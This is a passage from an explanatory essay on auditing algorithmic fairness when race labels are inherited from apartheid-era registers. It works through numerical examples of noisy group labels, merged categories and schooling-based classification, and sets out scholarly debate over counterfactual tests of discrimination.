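- The mistakes must fall at random. Staff marked claims as incorrect when parents did not manage to answer a letter, and recent immigrants probably found this harder. At Kolar Road, the station head ordered entries for whoever was outdoors in one settlement.
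- Both groups must have equal true rates. Some accusations may concern conduct that is equally common everywhere, but the South African schemes contested exactly this, and no data could settle it.
- The disadvantaged group must not be too large. If it made up 80% of the population in the hiring example, as Black South Africans roughly do in theirs, the first expression would be −0.17, and the constrained program would hire nobody at all.

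For an assigned status such as "Coloured", there is no correct label for the theorem to recover. The theorem is still a good reason to use equal opportunity when members of a minority have applied for jobs to prejudiced managers, the case Blum and Stangl had in mind.

### Wrong guesses about groups

So far the groups have been correct and only the target labels wrong. In many audits the group column is itself a guess. Let e₁ be the share of people in recorded group 1 who really belong to group 0, and e₀ the share of people in recorded group 0 who really belong to group 1. If the true rates of some outcome are R₁ and R₀, the measured rates M₁ and M₀ are mixtures:

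M₁ = (1 − e₁)R₁ + e₁R₀

M₀ = (1 − e₀)R₀ + e₀R₁

Subtracting one from the other gives

M₁ − M₀ = (1 − e₁ − e₀)(R₁ − R₀)

so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − e₁ − e₀). With e₁ = 0.1, e₀ = 0.2 and true rates of 3% and 2%, the measured rates are 2.9% and 2.2%. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.7, and a risk ratio of 1.5 reads as about 1.32. If the two error shares add up to 1, the recorded groups contain no information about the real ones and the measured gap is zero whatever the truth.

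Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, used this relation to adjust a constraint. With the error shares above, a developer who wants a true gap of at most 5 points should hold the measured gap to 3.5 points. Their method estimates the error shares from the noisy data, but it still assumes, as the formula does, that people placed in the wrong group have the same outcomes, on average, as the rest of their true group.

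That assumption often fails when the guess depends on where people live. Suppose 500 Black loan applicants live in poor segregated districts, where lenders approve 60% of them, and another 500 live in mixed districts, where lenders approve 80%. A thousand white applicants also live in the mixed districts and have the same 80% approval rate. The true gap between Black and white applicants is 10 points. An auditor who labels people Black only if they live in a segregated district compares 60% with 80% and reports a gap of 20 points, whereas the formula predicts 6.7. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found this pattern in American mortgage records, which state each applicant's race. Assigning race by a cut-off on neighbourhood composition, instead of using the recorded race, overestimated the disparity. Black and Hispanic applicants in neighbourhoods above the cut-off had lower approval rates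 than those elsewhere.

American regulators have relied on guesses of people's race because lenders generally may not ask for it outside mortgages. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, multiplies the probability of each race given a person's surname by the share of that race's population who live in the person's area, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It treats surname and address as unrelated among people of the same race, which is wrong wherever relatives live near one another. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) tests how these guesses affect an audit by matching North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, with car insurance premiums by postal area. Misclassification blended the groups and pulled the estimated gaps towards the majority, even where most guesses were right. But the errors also varied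 with an area's racial mix and wealth, and were still related to prices after the usual adjustments, so an estimated gap could be too large or too small.

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) examines the practice of counting a person whose race is not recorded as, say, 70% Black and 30% white. Even if these probabilities are accurate, the estimated disparity is biased when the remaining errors are related to the outcome. The bias disappears if race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded details, as when a manager decides from a file and the auditor has the whole file. Xin and colleagues describe a newer correction that instead requires surname to be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and location. An auditor therefore has to know something about how decisions were made before choosing a correction.

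In the South African audit of medical schemes, the statistician thought his surname method probably understated the gap, as the formula predicts. But the method would tend to leave Coloured providers with Afrikaans surnames out of the Black group. If those providers were found guilty less often than African providers, the audit could have overstated the gap for the combined group. Nobody collected the data that would show whether it did.

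### One rate for several groups

A correct column can also mislead if it combines several groups into one category. Suppose 600 African, 200 Coloured and 200 Indian people apply to an employer that hires 30% of its white applicants. If the column combines these three groups, the employer can reach demographic parity by hiring any 300 of the 1,000.

| | Applicants | Hired | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
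| African | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Coloured | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Indian | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| All three | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The risk ratio for African, Coloured and Indian applicants combined, measured against white applicants, is 1, but an African applicant has a third of a white applicant's chance. The employer could hire 300 of the 400 Coloured and Indian applicants and no Africans, and still satisfy the constraint. Even without ill will, a model that favours good schooling will tend to rank Coloured and Indian applicants above African ones, because the apartheid state spent more on schools for Indian and Coloured children than on schools for African children.

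Separate constraints for each group would prevent this, but they would keep apartheid's finer distinctions in use and make the estimates noisier. At a true rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for a group of 200 and 20 points for a group of 20. There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting groups, as the disagreement over Ethiopian and Gambian faces showed for "Black". A developer has to choose which differences within a category matter for the decision at hand.

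### A category made out of schooling

In all these examples, the groups existed before the outcome. South African officials sometimes reversed this order, inferring a person's race from schooling, work and friends. Suppose 1,000 people live near the line between white and Coloured, and half of them finished school. Officials register as white 80% of those who finished and 20% of those who didn't. An employer then hires half of the applicants who finished school and a tenth of those who didn't, without looking at race.

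| | Registered white | Registered Coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Schooled | 400 | 100 |
| Unschooled | 100 | 400 |
| Hired | 210 (42%) | 90 (18%) |

The groups differ by 60 percentage points in schooling, and officials produced the whole difference by how they drew the line between the groups. Hiring satisfies conditional parity given schooling, because the hiring rates at the two levels of schooling are 50% and 10% in both groups.

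The same table could also arise if the two groups of 500 already existed and the state gave 400 of its 500 school places to the white group. An equal split would have given each group 250 places, so 150 Coloured people missed school because of their race. At the employer's hiring rates, the Coloured group got 60 fewer jobs as a result, yet the hiring again satisfies conditional parity.

In the first history, the gap in hiring is a gap between schooled and unschooled people, and the injustice lies in what the register did to them next. In the second, holding schooling constant hides a racial injustice. Demographic parity doesn't distinguish the histories either, because both give 42% and 18%. In South Africa both happened at once, so an auditor with only these columns cannot work out how much of the 60 points came from each.

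### Changing only a person's race

One way to avoid choosing what to hold constant would be to ask a causal question: would this person have got the job if only her race had been different? Audit studies appear to answer it. In the best-known one, published in 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar CVs with Black- or white-sounding names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interview. Several definitions of algorithmic fairness make the same comparison inside a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects in which the analyst changes one item at a time.

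The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is confused to ask whether a person would have been treated differently had only their race been different. She objects that the question treats race as a set of outward signs, such as skin colour or a name, attached to a person who is otherwise complete without them. The usual objection is the practical one that nobody can change a person's race. If centuries of slavery, segregation and law made the categories, she argues, the signs affect how people interpret everything else about the person, so two applicants who differ "only" in race are not otherwise the same. She regards discrimination as a concept that both describes an act and judges it, so recognising it requires an account of what the categories are and a moral view of what is fair given that history.

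*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann 2020) extends the objection to machine learning. It discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. A causal diagram of this case has one arrow directly from sex to admission and a path through choice of department, and analysts treat only the direct arrow as discrimination. This requires *modularity*, the assumption that one arrow can change while the others stay the same.

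Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that some of these arrows do not represent causes. A thrown rock causes a window to break and comes before the break, whereas hydrogen and oxygen make up water. Mass and the Pope are similarly part of what Catholicism is. Modularity would imply that "Catholic" would keep its current meaning even if every Catholic began attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex is as a social status. An analyst who holds the choice of department constant therefore removes part of sex itself, whose effect she set out to measure.

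Defenders of such tests have answered in different ways. One answer moves the question from the person's race to the decision-maker's perception of it. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, consider a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to press charges. One can imagine changing the word "white" to "Black" in the report after the arrest and before the prosecutor reads it. The measure is the average difference in charging among people whom the police arrested:

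E[Y(Black) − Y(white) | arrested]

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor presses charges. This can detect discrimination by the prosecutor even if the police discriminated in making the arrests. To estimate it without an experiment, the researcher must assume that, among arrested people with the same recorded details, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would have decided under either description. The assumption would fail if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher never saw, and such statements were more common in white people's cases.

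Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, prefers to say that the CV experiment changes a signal for race. Employers take the name as information about the applicant, so a difference in callbacks is evidence of racial discrimination rather than of a dislike of certain names. He thinks one can accept this whether or not race is socially constructed.

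A third defence grants that race is made up of other features. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) compares race to a colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is crimson, and also because it is red. Both explanations are true, at different levels of detail, even though the object can't stop being red without changing shade. Race could likewise be a summary of ancestry, appearance, name, schooling and social position, and still be a cause. The summary has to be consistent, meaning that different ways of changing the details have the same effect, or nearly the same, whenever they amount to the same change of race.

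The merged groups above show how an inherited category can fail that requirement. If race caused the differences in hiring, changing an applicant from white to "Black" would lower her chance of being hired from 30% to 10% if she became African, and raise it to 70% if she became Indian. The average effect is zero, which is wrong for both groups. A consistent summary would need to separate at least these two groups.

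In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann turn to the argument about perception. A prosecutor who perceives a suspect as Black may also form beliefs about poverty or past crimes. A researcher who holds criminal record constant has either assumed that the prosecutor forms no such beliefs, which they find implausible, or decided that acting on them is not discrimination. They object to researchers presenting the second, a moral judgment, as a statistical one. They do not consider tests of discrimination impossible, but they ask researchers to state and defend their assumptions.

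Mossé and colleagues agree that someone must judge which comparison is relevant, and see their framework as a way to make that judgment explicit. Weinberger agrees that social and moral questions decide whether a signal counts as a signal for race. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether "cause" is a good word for the relation, which an auditor doesn't need to settle. If two job applications differ only in the name and just one gets a call, the employer has to explain the difference under any of these theories.

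The narrow test is unusually clear for registers, because the entry was a word on a card that an official could change, as happened several times with Vic Wilkinson's. An experimenter could in principle have sent the employer in the schooling example pairs of applicants with equal schooling and different cards. She would have found no difference, and rightly concluded that this employer did not react to the card. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection would apply if she then concluded that race had nothing to do with the gap between 42% and 18%, because for people near the line, schooling was part of what officials meant by race. Similarly, if an honest clerk treats all police files with an entry for "suspicious activity" alike, a test of the clerk will miss the discrimination that took place when another officer made the entry.

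### Five options and their costs

A developer or auditor who has inherited such a column can still choose what to do with it.

| Option | What it makes possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the category for auditing only | Comparing outcomes by the groups that suffered discrimination | Keeps the old categories in use |
| Ask people to identify themselves | Replacing officials' or statisticians' guesses | People may conceal their identity, or claim one for an advantage |
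| Record past treatment instead of race | Directing redress at people who were harmed | Needs proof, and misses discrimination by race today |
| Relabel by fresh investigation | Estimating the facts behind a target label | Intrudes on many innocent people |
| Build no model | Avoiding the automation of old suspicions | Leaves decisions to people whose bias is harder to measure |

Keeping the category for auditing means storing it where neither the model nor the caseworkers can see it. India's Supreme Court similarly ordered caste removed from prisoners' registers but allowed it in national statistics. An auditor with access to the category can detect gaps like those in the first example. However, Blum and Stangl's correction may no longer be possible, because it sometimes needs a different rule for each group. The model would have to infer the group from other features, which would defeat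 the purpose of hiding the category.

Self-identification respects people's own account of themselves, and a form can offer more choices than an old register did. But Lamy and colleagues point out that people may hide their group for fear of mistreatment. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 members of group 1 declare themselves members of group 0, which also has 1,000 members. Then e₀ is 200/1,200, and the measured gap is 83% of the true one, provided that those who hide fare the same as those who don't. People who have been treated worst may have the strongest reason to hide, in which case the audit would miss more of the gap. Where the category brings a benefit, people have a reason to claim it, and the state soon returns to checking claims, as the Western Cape's education department tried to do with Glen Snyman. Self-description is also a poor guide to discrimination by people who judge by appearance.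 Kohler-Hausmann recounts a 2015 case in which the US government accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. The judge excluded a study because its two observers had decided by eye who looked Hispanic, although an officer who targeted Hispanic drivers would presumably have done the same.

Recording how the state treated people would replace labels such as "Coloured" with facts such as "the state removed this family from its home under the Group Areas Act" or "the tax office listed this person as a fraud suspect". These facts would separate the two histories in the schooling example, because a record that the state refused someone a school place is different from a record that officials reclassified them. They also suit redress better than race does, since the aim is to compensate for what happened. But the evidence is often gone. Dutch staff deleted the results of their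 searches by nationality, and Plecker altered Virginia's birth records. Someone would have to decide each claim, and the Dutch compensation scheme shows that this can produce thousands of new doubtful labels. Few South Africans born after 1991 have an official classification or a removal order in their own name, though many grew up with the consequences. Records of past treatment would also miss some current discrimination, since an employer who rejects Black applicants does so whether or not the state evicted their grandparents. Benthall and Haynes's proposal to group people by segregation has the same problem.

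Fresh investigation works only for labels that refer to a matter of fact, such as whether someone committed fraud. The sample has to be random, because an authority that checks only the people it suspects will produce another record like the first example's. If 10% of people have committed fraud, an authority needs to investigate about 860 people in each group to estimate the rate to within 2 points, and about 780 of them will be innocent people who still have to hand over their bank statements. The authority also has to define fraud in advance and keep its investigators from treating an unanswered letter as proof. It can then use its estimates of the true rates in each group to estimate how far the old record was wrong. Fresh investigation does not help with old files if the rules have changed since, which is why the Dutch agency's researchers declined to judge theirs again.

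The case for building no model is strongest when the target is an assigned status, because no investigation can then supply a better label. A program that predicts who would have been on the register has no defensible use in deciding anything about a person, whatever constraint it satisfies. For fraud or crime the choice is harder, because the alternative is usually a caseworker or police officer who may also be biased. Amsterdam's caseworkers also wrongly investigated some groups more often than others, and the city could measure this only because it had kept records while testing Smart Check. An authority without a model could still check claims at random, which would treat every group alike and require no prediction. Random checks would catch fewer fraudsters per investigation than a good model trained on sound labels, but an authority whose only labels are old suspicions does not have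 such a model.
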